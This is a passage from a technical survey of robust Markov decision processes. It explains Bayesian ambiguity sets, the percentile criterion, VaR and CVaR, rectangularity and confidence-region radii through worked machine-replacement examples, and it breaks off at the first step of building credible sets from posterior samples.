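# Bayesian ambiguity sets and posterior credible regions in robust Markov decision processes

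## Planning with an uncertain model: the background

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. A system moves from state to state, partly by chance and partly in response to a planner's actions, and each step brings a reward. The model goes back to the operations research of the late 1940s and 1950s, where inventory management was a typical use (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). MDPs are now also the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions.

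To solve an MDP, the planner needs its transition probabilities and rewards. The planner usually estimates these from limited data, so a policy that is best for the estimated model may do badly in the real system. In a robust MDP, the planner replaces the single estimate with a set of candidate models, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. The ambiguity set is Bayesian when the planner builds it from a posterior distribution, which describes how probable different models are given the data.

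### The return of a policy

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a starting distribution over states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards. The value function v gives the return from each starting state.

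Take a machine that either works or is broken. An owner who runs a working machine earns 1, and the machine still works in the next period with probability p. Otherwise it breaks for good and earns nothing more. The owner can instead sell the working machine for 2.8, which ends the problem. Let γ be 0.9. The return v from always running the machine must equal this period's reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

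v = 1 + 0.9 p v, so v = 1 / (1 − 0.9p).

If p is 0.9, running is worth 5.26 and the owner should not sell. The first equation is a small case of the Bellman equation, which for a policy with one action per state reads

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′),

with the sum over next states s′. For the optimal value function, a maximum over actions takes the place of the policy's own action. The right-hand side is a contraction: applying it to two different guesses at v brings them closer together by a factor of at least γ. A planner can therefore start from any guess, apply the equation repeatedly, and converge on the one solution. Grand-Clément also proves that when the model is known, some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting point.

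### Why transitions are harder than rewards

The return depends on the rewards in a very simple way. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Collecting the rewards by state and action instead of by date gives

return = Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) = u·r,

which is the form that Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use. The occupancy vector u depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards, so for a fixed policy and known transitions the return is linear in r. With p = 0.9 the owner runs the machine a discounted 5.26 times. A reward of 1.1 instead of 1 raises the return by exactly a tenth. If the reward is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the average of the two returns is the return at the average reward.

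This does not hold for p, because the machine has to survive every earlier period to earn anything in a later one. The return from running is therefore 1 + 0.9p + 0.81p² + 0.729p³ and so on, and an error in p enters once in the second period, twice in the third, and so on. If p is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the return drops from 5.26 to 3.57, and if p is 1, it rises to 10. The average of 3.57 and 10 is 6.79, well above the 5.26 at the average p. When several probabilities are uncertain, the return also contains products of different probabilities. Grand-Clément shows this in a five-state example where the probability of one transition out of the first state is multiplied by the probability of another transition out of the second.

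When only the rewards are uncertain, finding the worst model in a set means minimizing a linear function, which is easy for many kinds of set. With uncertain transitions, the return is in general not a convex function of the model, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that the robust problem is NP-hard for general ambiguity sets, even convex ones. Much of the field therefore works with rectangular sets, in which the worst case is independent for each state-action pair.

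### From data to posterior samples

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it by Bayes' rule, which makes the posterior probability of a model proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that model.

The usual prior for transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter φ_i for each possible next state i and a density proportional to the product of the terms p_i^(φ_i − 1). It is convenient because updating it only requires counting. If the data contain n_i moves to state i, the new parameter is φ_i + n_i (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*). *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives an example with three next states, a prior of (1, 1, 1) and observed counts of 3, 2 and 5. The posterior is then Dirichlet with parameters (4,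 3, 6), and its mean is about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). The true probabilities in the example are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), so after ten observations the posterior mean is close to the truth, but the posterior is still widely spread.

A Gaussian model is a common choice for real-valued rewards. After n observations with sample mean m, and with little prior information, the posterior for the mean reward is centred on m with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single observation. For example, if σ is 0.5, the posterior standard deviation of the mean after 25 observations is 0.1. When σ is unknown, the planner first updates a distribution over σ and then uses it to update the mean.

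A posterior sample is one complete model drawn from the posterior. For a small MDP with independent Dirichlet priors, this means drawing a probability vector for every state-action pair. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) adopt this setting in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. Richer models don't allow such direct sampling, and *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes exact posteriors over high-dimensional dynamics as intractable. Planners then rely on approximate samplers such as Markov chain Monte Carlo. With the samples, the planner can compute a policy's return in each model and estimate how that return is distributed.

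Suppose the machine's owner starts with a uniform prior on p and has a log of nine periods in which machines of this make were running, none of which ended in a breakdown. With two outcomes, the Dirichlet posterior is a Beta distribution, here Beta(10, 1). The posterior probability that p lies below x is x^10, and the posterior mean of p is 10/11, or about 0.91.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even an owner who knew p exactly would not know how much a given machine will earn. With p = 0.9, one machine might break after its first period and earn 1, while another lasts ten periods and earns a discounted 6.51. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this internal uncertainty, and contrast it with parametric uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself. To separate the two, they imagine a planner running the same policy many times in a single MDP, where the totals vary because of internal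 uncertainty. They then imagine the planner drawing many MDPs from the posterior and averaging over many runs in each, so that differences between the averages reflect parametric uncertainty. The return is already an average over runs, so it does not include internal variation. The guarantees in Bayesian robust MDPs concern only parametric uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate.

*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) points out that replacing the posterior with its mean before planning mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because even if every candidate model is deterministic, their average is random. The mean model also gives the wrong average return, because of the nonlinearity above. In the machine example, the return at the posterior mean of p is 5.50, whereas the mean of the return over the posterior is 6.27, and neither figure measures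 how low the owner's return could be.

### Worst cases, credible regions and tail measures

If the ambiguity set is 𝒫 and ρ(π, P) is the return of policy π under model P, the robust problem is

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P).

Robust planning is often described as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an opponent, conventionally called "nature", then picks the model in 𝒫 that gives that policy the lowest return. For the set of all p between 0.8 and 1, the worst return from running the machine is 3.57, at p = 0.8, which is still better than selling.

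A credible region at level 95% is a set that contains the true model with posterior probability of at least 95%. More than one set can meet this condition. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) lists two usual choices for a single parameter: the interval that leaves equal probability in each tail, and the interval of highest posterior density. For the machine, these are 0.692 to 0.997 and 0.741 to 1. Both contain p with probability 95%, but the worst return from running is 2.65 over the first and 3.00 over the second.

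The planner can also use the distribution of the return directly, without the set. Let δ be the failure probability that the planner will accept, here 5%. Value at risk (VaR) is the highest level that the return reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Running the machine has a VaR of 3.00, since p is at least 0.741 with probability 95%. Choosing the policy with the highest VaR is called the percentile criterion. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst δ share of the posterior, which is 2.58 for the machine. With 100 equally weighted posterior samples ranked from worst to best, the 5% VaR is the sixth return and the CVaR is the mean of the first five.

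CVaR is never above VaR and can be far below it. VaR stays the same however bad the worst 5% of models are, which Brown and colleagues consider a drawback when failures are rare but catastrophic. They also note that VaR is hard to optimize, while CVaR has a convex form. Both terms come from finance, where they often describe internal uncertainty, but here they describe the posterior over models.

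### Two readings of "95%"

Petrik and Russell define a return estimate as safe if it is at or below the true return with probability at least 1 − δ, and they specify which probability they mean. In the Bayesian interpretation, the data are fixed and the model is random. For example, given this log of nine periods, 95% of the posterior probability lies on models in which running the machine returns at least 3.00. In the frequentist interpretation, the probability is how often the bound would hold if someone repeatedly collected new data sets from the same fixed model and recalculated the bound each time.

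The Bayesian and frequentist guarantees can disagree. Suppose the true p is 0.73, for a true return of 2.92. In 5.9% of logs, all nine periods pass without a breakdown, and the owner announces a lower bound of 3.00, which is too high. Every other log gives a bound that is low enough, so the procedure fails slightly more than 5% of the time. If the true p is 0.75, it never fails, because no log of nine periods can produce a bound above 3.00. Averaged over values of p drawn from the uniform prior, the failure rate is exactly 5%. The Bayesian guarantee is therefore only as good as the prior. A frequentist guarantee has to hold whatever the true model is, which tends to require larger sets. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) takes the frequentist approach, setting the radius of the ambiguity set so that the robust value bounds the true one with high probability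 over the data.

### Must the set contain the true model?

The owner's decision depends on the size of the set. The largest set contains every model that the posterior allows. Under a Dirichlet posterior, that means every possible probability vector, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the resulting criterion useless. The worst case is then p = 0, where running the machine is worth 1, so the owner sells it for 2.8 even though its expected return is 6.27. The equal-tailed credible interval is a valid 95% region, but its worst-case return is 2.65, so the owner still sells. A set that is too small overstates the guaranteed return. Over the interval from 0.9 to 1, the worst-case return is 5.26, but p lies in that interval with a probability of only 65%, so 5.26 is not a 95% guarantee.

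The credible region is the natural compromise. If the set contains the true model, then for any policy, the worst return over the set is no higher than the true return. A set that contains the true model with probability 95% therefore gives a lower bound on the true return that holds with probability 95%. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) likewise notes, for a related class of problems, that a set with the containment guarantee satisfies the weaker Bayesian requirement of feasibility.

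The converse is false, as the machine example shows. Suppose the ambiguity set contains only the value p = 0.741. The posterior is continuous, so this set contains the true p with probability zero. Yet the worst return over it is 3.00, the same as over the whole interval from 0.741 to 1, and the true return from running is at least 3.00 with probability 95%.

The example is easy because it has only one uncertain number, and a lower value never helps the owner. With three or more possible next states, which errors are harmful depends on how much each next state is worth, which depends on the policy, which in turn depends on the ambiguity set. Does the ambiguity set for a full MDP have to contain the true model, or does it only have to bound the return of the policy the planner chooses? If bounding the return is enough, how much smaller can the set be?

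## Percentile optimization, 2007 to 2010

The percentile criterion, which needs no ambiguity set, comes from Delage and Mannor, who proposed it in 2007 in a conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, and developed it further in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). Their problem is

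maximize y over policies π and numbers y, subject to Pr(ρ(π, M) ≥ y | data) ≥ 1 − δ,

where M is a complete model drawn from the posterior and ρ(π, M) is the return of π under M. The largest y for a fixed policy is its VaR, so the planner chooses the policy and its guarantee together.

### Between the average model and the worst case

In a July 2007 talk, *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, Mannor (2007) described ignoring model uncertainty as the standard approach in machine learning and operations research. Mannor illustrated the consequences with data from a women's clothing retailer that had to decide which customers to send a catalogue. The retailer's MDP had 64 states and covered 1.7 million customers. Even with 657,000 observations in each of 250 subsamples, estimates of the average value of a customer ranged from about 24 to 31 dollars, with a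 standard deviation of 2 dollars.

Optimization adds a further error, because a planner picks the policy with the highest estimated return, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose each of two actions gives a reward of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, and the planner tries each action once. The higher of the two estimates is 0.75 on average, although each action has an expected reward of 0.5.

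Planning for the worst case is too pessimistic, and led the machine's owner to sell for far less than the expected return. Delage and Mannor presented the percentile criterion as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism, with δ setting the balance. At δ = 0.5 the planner maximizes the median return, and as δ approaches zero the criterion approaches the worst case over every model the posterior allows.

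### Gaussian rewards

The criterion has an exact and efficient solution when the transition probabilities are known and the posterior for the reward vector r is Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A policy with occupancy vector u has return u·r. This is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean u·μ and variance uᵀΣu. Hence

Pr(u·r ≥ y) = 1 − Φ((y − u·μ) / √(uᵀΣu)),

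where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability is at least 1 − δ exactly when the fraction inside Φ is at most Φ⁻¹(δ), which equals −Φ⁻¹(1 − δ). The highest level that the planner can guarantee with this policy is therefore

y = u·μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) √(uᵀΣu).

In words, the guarantee is the mean return minus a multiple of its standard deviation. For δ = 5% the multiple is 1.645.

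The planner must still choose u. A non-negative vector u is the occupancy vector of some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σ u(s′, a) = q(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a).

The left-hand sum is over actions, the right-hand sum is over all state-action pairs, and q is the starting distribution. The equation sets the discounted visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. All these constraints are linear in u.

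Without the square root, the objective would be linear too, and the problem would be the usual linear program for an MDP with average rewards. The square root is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)u, so it is convex in u. As long as δ is at most one half, the square root's multiplier is not negative, and the planner maximizes a concave function subject to linear constraints. This problem is a second-order cone program. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) notes that commercial solvers such as CPLEX, Gurobi and MOSEK handle such programs efficiently. The planner recovers the policy from the optimal u by dividing each u(s, a) by the total for state s.

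A case with one state and two actions, A and B, shows the effect of the square root. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, so the discount weights sum to 10. Each observation of either reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. The planner has 25 observations of A, averaging 1.00, and one observation of B, at 1.05, so the posterior standard deviations are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. A planner who uses the average rewards always takes B and expects 10.5, but the 5% VaR of that policy is only 2.28. Always taking A has a VaR of 8.36. Taking B about 5% of the time is optimal, with a VaR of 8.41, because the errors in the two estimates are independent and partly cancel. The planner therefore does better by randomizing, which is never necessary in an MDP with a known model.

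The formula for y is also the worst return over an ellipsoid of reward vectors around μ, so the criterion can also be read as a robust problem. Its weakness, as *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* points out, is that the planner has to supply the precise distribution of the rewards, and a wrong variance makes the guarantee wrong.

### The machine-replacement experiment

Mannor's talk includes a test of the cone program on a machine that ages through 50 states. In each state the owner can repair the machine or leave it alone, aiming to minimize discounted cost. All costs are Gaussian. In the earlier states, leaving the machine alone costs 0 on average with a variance of 0.01, and a repair costs 130 on average with a variance of 1. In state 50, leaving it alone costs 100 on average with a variance of 800, and a repair costs 130 on average with a variance of 20.

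The criteria lead to different choices in state 50. On average, leaving the machine alone costs 30 less than repairing it. But the cost that the owner can be 99% sure of not exceeding is 100 + 2.33 × 28.3, or about 166, for leaving it alone, and 130 + 2.33 × 4.5, or about 140, for a repair. Based on the cost of that step, an owner who plans with average costs should leave the machine alone, and one who wants a 99% guarantee should repair it. The cost of a repair in an earlier state has an even narrower spread, with a 99% level of about 132, but the owner then pays sooner, so discounting reduces the cost by less.

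Mannor compared the percentile policy with the average-cost policy and a robust policy, using histograms of discounted cost with the 99% levels marked. For Gaussian costs the cone program is exact, so no stationary policy has a better 99% level than the percentile policy as long as the costs come from the assumed distribution. The experiment therefore illustrates how the policies differ but does not test what happens when the planner's distribution is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) came closer to testing this. It used a 50-state machine with Gaussian rewards, deterministic transitions, a discount factor of 0.8 and 10,000 runs, and then replaced the Gaussian reward for not repairing in state 50 with a mixture of Gaussians.

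### Why the other cases are hard

The problem is NP-hard outside the Gaussian case, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Mannor stated this result both for the general problem and for the case where only the rewards are uncertain. The second result may seem surprising, since the return is then linear in r.

A small example with one state, two actions (A and B) and three equally likely reward models shows where the difficulty comes from. Setting δ to one third lets the planner ignore one model. Both actions give a reward of 1 in the first model. In the second, A gives 1 and B gives −5, and in the third these rewards are swapped. Always taking A guarantees 1 per period because the planner can ignore the third model, and always taking B guarantees the same because the planner can ignore the second. Mixing the actions equally gives an average of −2 in both the second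 and third models. The planner can ignore only one of them, so the guarantee drops to −2. The objective therefore has two separate local maxima, and when their values differ, a local search method can stop at the lower one.

With known transitions, once the planner has decided which models to ignore, maximizing the lowest u·r over the remaining models is a linear program. Choosing which models to ignore is hard because there are so many combinations. With 100 posterior samples and δ = 5%, there are about 75 million ways to choose five samples to ignore, and with 1,000 samples and 50 to ignore there are about 10^85. Gaussian rewards avoid this search because the percentile depends only on the mean and the variance.

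Uncertain transitions add a second difficulty, which remains even after the planner has decided which models to ignore. In an ordinary MDP, the planner can choose the best action in each state given the values of the next states. With several models, the best action may differ from one model to another, but the planner must commit to one policy before knowing which model is true. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the Bellman optimality condition therefore no longer has to hold within each model. The values still obey the Bellman equation for the shared policy, but that equation multiplies two unknowns, the probability of an action and the value of the next state, and these products make the problem non-convex.

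This second difficulty has little to do with percentiles, because finding the policy with the best weighted average return over a finite list of models is already NP-hard. *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) cites a proof of this.

### A second-order approximation for uncertain transitions

For Dirichlet posteriors over transitions with known rewards, Delage and Mannor used an approximation that Mannor had developed earlier with Duncan Simester, Peng Sun and John Tsitsiklis. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation in matrix form is v = r + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹r. Let P̂ be the posterior mean of P, let D = P − P̂ be the error, and write X̂ for (I − γP̂)⁻¹ and v̂ for X̂r, the value function under the mean model. Expanding the inverse in powers of D gives

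v = v̂ + γX̂Dv̂ + γ²X̂DX̂Dv̂ + …

The next step is to average over the posterior. The error D has mean zero, so the second term disappears. The third depends only on the covariances of the transition probabilities, which follow from the Dirichlet parameters. If Q̂ is the posterior mean of DX̂D, dropping the higher terms leaves an approximate expected return of

F(π) = q·v̂ + γ² q·X̂Q̂v̂.

For the machine with nine logged periods, the mean model gives a return of 5.50, and the second-order term adds 0.93 to make 6.43. The exact posterior mean is 6.27, so the correction removes most of the error but overshoots by 0.16.

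Delage and Mannor proposed choosing the policy that maximizes F. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the theorem that, for δ of at most one half, the VaR of this policy is within O(1/√(δN)) of the best possible VaR, where N is the smallest number of transitions observed from any state-action pair.

F estimates the average return and does not contain δ, so the planner gets the same policy for a 1% guarantee as for a 50% one. The theorem holds because the gap between the average and the percentile shrinks as data accumulate. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity falls more than k standard deviations below its mean is at most 1/k², so the lower δ-quantile lies at most 1/√δ standard deviations below the mean. The posterior standard deviation of the return shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the gap is at most on the order of 1/√(δN), which is the rate in the theorem.

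When data are scarce, the best action can differ between the two criteria. Suppose a buyer offers 3.2 for the machine instead of 2.8. Running it is better under F, by 6.43 to 3.2, but the 5% VaR of running is 3.00, so selling is better under the percentile criterion. This gap is consistent with the theorem. At δ = 5%, δN stays below 1 until every action has been observed at least 20 times in every state, so a single rarely tried action is enough to keep the bound loose.

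Maximizing F is also harder than solving the cone program. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that maximizing F over policies is not a convex problem, although global optimization methods have found useful solutions in practice. Mannor put the practical limit in 2007 at around 1,000 states. F can be evaluated efficiently for a given policy, but no one has a comparable guarantee for finding the policy that maximizes it. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz later overstated the result when they wrote that Delage and Mannor's problem can be solved efficiently for independent Dirichlet priors.

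Later researchers used a ten-state machine problem from the 2010 paper as a test case for uncertain transitions. In the version used in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the machine earns 20 in each of its first seven states, nothing in the eighth, 18 in an ordinary repair state and 10 in a long repair state. The policy that was optimal for the estimated transition probabilities performed worse after even small changes in them.

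### Direct solvers after 2010

Later attempts to solve the criterion directly mostly replace the posterior with a finite list of models, called scenarios. These can be posterior samples or estimates from different methods. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz allow any joint distribution of rewards and transitions over the list. They work with costs, but the formulation is the same for returns. A binary variable for each scenario records whether it counts towards the guarantee. The counted scenarios must have a total probability of at least 1 − δ, and the same policy must return at least y in each of them.

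If the policy must take one fixed action in each state, linear inequalities can represent the products of policy and value exactly. The resulting mixed-integer linear program gives the true optimum for the listed scenarios, but it grows quickly. In one version, the number of variables is proportional to scenarios × actions × states², which is 500,000 for 100 scenarios, two actions and 50 states. A second version is smaller by a factor of the number of states.

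Restricting the planner to fixed actions can increase the guaranteed cost. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give an example with one state, two actions and two equally likely scenarios. In one scenario the first action has cost 0 and the second has cost 2, and in the other these costs are swapped. At a 90% level the planner cannot ignore either scenario, so a fixed action guarantees only a total cost of 2/(1 − γ). Choosing each action with equal probability halves this cost. But when the policy may randomize, the linear inequalities no longer represent the products exactly and provide only a bound on the optimum.

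Solving each scenario separately as an ordinary MDP, once for its best policy and once for its worst, narrows the search. The percentiles of these returns bracket the optimal guaranteed return y. A scenario whose best return lies below the bracket can never count towards the guarantee, and one whose worst return lies above it always counts. A fast heuristic first picks a sufficient share of the scenarios with the highest best-case returns, then looks for a policy with a good worst case over them. This works because the percentile problem becomes a robust MDP once the counted scenarios are fixed. For a finite list of models, the percentile criterion is therefore equivalent to choosing the most favourable ambiguity set among those whose probability is at least 1 − δ. The method was applied to stocking relief goods for slow disasters such as famines, where the optimal value is the smallest budget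 that covers expected costs with the required probability.

*Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (2021) observes that integer programs for these problems had so far worked only for small MDPs. Ahluwalia and colleagues instead search over policies, starting with a separate optimal policy for each model. The percentile of those policies' returns is an upper limit on what any shared policy can guarantee. The algorithm then picks a state and creates one branch for each action there, forcing all models to take that action. It recomputes the limit in each branch and drops the branch if the limit is below what the best shared policy found so far guarantees. This was faster than the integer program on larger problems, and Ahluwalia and colleagues report the same advantage for the percentile version. Their tests included Delage and Mannor's machine with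 uncertain transitions and a model of when to start HIV treatment.

An exact solution for a set of posterior samples only approximates the solution for the full posterior. The planner picks the policy that looks best on those particular samples, so the policy's sample percentile tends to be higher than its percentile under the full posterior. The same bias arose in choosing the better-looking of two equal actions. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz rely on the approximation being good when the sample is large enough, but each extra scenario makes the integer program bigger.

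Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe work from 2012 in which Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling changed the objective instead. Their planner draws N models from the posterior, finds the k in which the policy does worst, and evaluates the policy in one of these at random. With suitable k and N, this approximates CVaR. Chen and Bowling showed that objectives of this kind are tractable when the weight on each percentile never increases from the worst models to the best. CVaR and the worst case meet this condition, but the percentile criterion does not because it puts all its weight on a single percentile and none on the worse ones. Even for tractable objectives, their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the planning horizon only for uncertain rewards. It is exponential for uncertain transitions because the best policy may depend on the whole history. Delage and Mannor avoided this complication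 by considering only policies that depend on the current state.

Products of unknowns still appear in recent work. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) replaces the posterior with a fixed uncertainty set and adds constraints on the policy, but the resulting cone program still has bilinear, and hence non-convex, constraints. Most work on larger problems computes only a lower bound on the percentile, by solving a robust MDP with a rectangular ambiguity set.

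## Confidence and credible regions as ambiguity sets

Robust MDPs predate the percentile criterion. Satia and Lave studied worst-case planning over sets of transition probabilities in 1973. The modern theory dates from Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (a 2002 report, published as a journal article in 2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Both used confidence regions for the estimated probabilities as their sets. Robust MDPs became the usual substitute for the percentile criterion because they are much easier to solve and their solution comes with a guarantee when the set probably contains the true model.

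### The robust Bellman operator

A robust planner changes the ordinary Bellman update in one place. Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of candidate probability vectors for the next state after action a in state s. The robust Bellman operator maps a guess v at the value function to

(T̂v)(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ p·v],

where p·v is the expected value of the next state under p. Take the machine from the earlier examples, with a selling price of 2.8 and a survival probability between 0.741 and 1. Starting from v = 0, the first update gives 2.8, because selling beats a single reward of 1. The second gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.741 × 2.8, or 2.87, so running the machine is now better. Further updates converge on 3.00, the worst-case return from running it. Iyengar proved that this convergence is general, because T̂ is a contraction with the same factor γ as the ordinary operator.

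Each update requires finding the worst p in the set, which is a small optimization problem. This is easy when the set is a ball in the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two probability vectors. If the radius is ψ, the planner sorts the next states by value and moves a probability of up to ψ/2 from the best ones to the worst one. For S states, this takes time proportional to S log S, compared with S for an ordinary expectation.

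In a short conference version, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness requires practically no extra computation. Iyengar's timings are less favourable. On random problems with 500 states and ten actions, robust value iteration needed about as many iterations as ordinary value iteration but took a little under twice the time (8.8 seconds against 4.7). With 2,000 states, it took nearly five times as long. Iyengar had not optimized the code, and even a factor of five is small compared with the exponential searches that the percentile criterion can require.

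### What rectangularity assumes

The robust Bellman operator computes the worst case separately for each state-action pair, so it suits rectangular sets. Iyengar showed that the robust Bellman equation gives the exact worst-case return only for such sets. For other sets, it gives a lower bound.

A small MDP from Grand-Clément shows that the bound can be loose. From the start, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. The second action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives none, and both lead back to the start. Suppose the planner knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing each action half the time leads to the good state half the time, whatever p is, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 2.37. In the rectangular version, the worst case combines p = 0.1 for the first action with p = 0.9 for the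 second, although p cannot have both values at once. Every policy then reaches the good state only a tenth of the time, for a return of 0.47.

In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem developed a weaker condition under which nature chooses separately for each state but jointly for all actions in that state. This keeps the link between the two actions in the example and restores the return of 2.37. It doesn't help when different states are linked, for example when one unknown feature of a disease affects how patients progress from every stage.

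Rectangularity also lets nature choose a new p each time the system returns to the same state, whereas the true probabilities are usually fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui treated the two cases as separate problems. They estimated the sets as if the probabilities were fixed, because time-varying probabilities are hard to estimate, and planned as if they varied, because fixed probabilities are hard to plan for. For a discounted problem with an infinite horizon, they proved that both cases give the same optimal worst-case value when the planner's policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Iyengar proved the same for the value of any stationary policy, because nature's best response to one is to repeat the same choice on every visit. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, also study the relation between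 the fixed (static) problem and the time-varying one (the game). Stationary policies don't allow learning, however, and a planner facing fixed but unknown probabilities could do better by adapting to what it observes.

### From containment to a lower bound

Let P* be the true model and 𝒫 any ambiguity set that contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever P* is in 𝒫,

min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P) ≤ ρ(π, P*) for every policy π,

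since the minimum of a list is never above any one of its members. The inequality covers all policies at once, so it also covers the policy that the planner chooses after looking at the data. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, note that this argument does not need the set to be rectangular.

Let ρ̂ be the highest worst-case return over 𝒫 that any policy can achieve. The policy that achieves it has a true return of at least ρ̂ with probability at least 1 − δ, so its VaR, and therefore the optimal VaR, is at least ρ̂. Solving the robust MDP thus gives a policy for the percentile criterion and a lower bound on the criterion's optimal value, without searching over which models to ignore.

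Petrik and Russell give a second proof that works state by state. Fix a policy, let v be its true value function and let v̂ be its robust value function, so that v = Tv and v̂ = T̂v̂, where T and T̂ are the ordinary and robust updates for this policy. Suppose that T̂v̂ ≤ Tv̂ in every state. Then

v̂ − v = T̂v̂ − Tv ≤ Tv̂ − Tv = γP(v̂ − v),

where P is the true transition matrix under the policy. Applying the inequality k times gives v̂ − v ≤ γᵏPᵏ(v̂ − v), and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as k grows, so v̂ ≤ v. The rewards cancel, and the assumption reduces to one condition for each state s with its chosen action a:

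min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of p·v̂ ≤ p*(s, a)·v̂,

where p*(s, a) is the true vector. The condition holds whenever 𝒫(s, a) contains p*(s, a), but it concerns only one value function, v̂, and this leaves room for smaller sets.

A planner who relies on containment needs all the sets to contain their true vectors at once. With S states and A actions, there are SA sets. If each set misses its true vector with probability at most δ/(SA), then by the union bound, the probability that at least one set misses is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most δ.

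Without this correction, the joint confidence can be far lower than the confidence for each row. In one of Iyengar's experiments, on when to stop a random process with 100 states, each row of the transition matrix had its own set with a confidence level of up to 95%. At 95%, if the errors in the rows are independent, the probability that all 100 sets contain the true rows is only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At that level, the robust policy's value was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's under the estimated model, but more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's in the worst case. However, the robust policy was optimized for the worst case over these same sets, so it was bound to do at least as well on that measure.

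### The distribution-free ball

The frequentist version of the ball needs no prior. Its centre is the vector of observed frequencies, and for a pair with n observations its radius is

ψ = √((2/n) · log(SA·2^S/δ)).

Petrik and Russell derive this in three steps. First, the L1 distance between the estimated and true vectors is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. Second, for a single group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error above ψ/2 to exp(−ψ²n/2). Third, the union bound multiplies this limit by 2^S − 2, the number of groups excluding the empty group and the group of all states. Setting the result equal to δ/(SA) and solving for ψ gives the formula.

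Because of the 2^S term, the squared radius grows in proportion to the number of states. For 50 states, two actions and δ = 5%, the logarithm is 42.3, of which 34.7 comes from 2^S. After 100 observations of a pair, the radius is 0.92, so nature can move 46% of the probability to the worst next state. Without the 2^S term, the radius would be 0.39. The term multiplies the data needed for a given radius by 5.6 with 50 states and by 36 with 500. Two probability vectors differ by at most 2 in L1 distance, so with 21 or fewer observations of a pair, the ball for the 50-state problem contains every possible vector and the data do not narrow the set. The total data needed for a given radius grows roughly with the square of the number of states, since there are more pairs and each pair needs more observations.

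Much of this radius protects against harmless errors. If the planner knows in advance how the states rank by value, only groups of the best or worst states matter, and there are about S of those instead of 2^S. Petrik and Russell show that the radius then falls to √((2/n) · log(S²A/δ)), which is 0.48 in the 50-state example. Inventory problems can have such a ranking, because more stock is never worse, and so can medical problems where the patient's health only declines. The planning algorithm must then keep its value functions consistent with the ranking.

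Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) also used other shapes. Iyengar set the size of a relative-entropy region from a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is S − 1, so this region also grows with the number of states. Nilim and El Ghaoui included a region that used a Dirichlet prior, but considered a fully Bayesian approach impractical because the planner would have to know the whole prior distribution.

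### The credible ball from posterior samples

A Bayesian planner can measure the spread of the posterior directly instead of bounding it with an inequality. Petrik and Russell do this for each state-action pair as follows:

1. Draw m probability vectors from the posterior for that pair.
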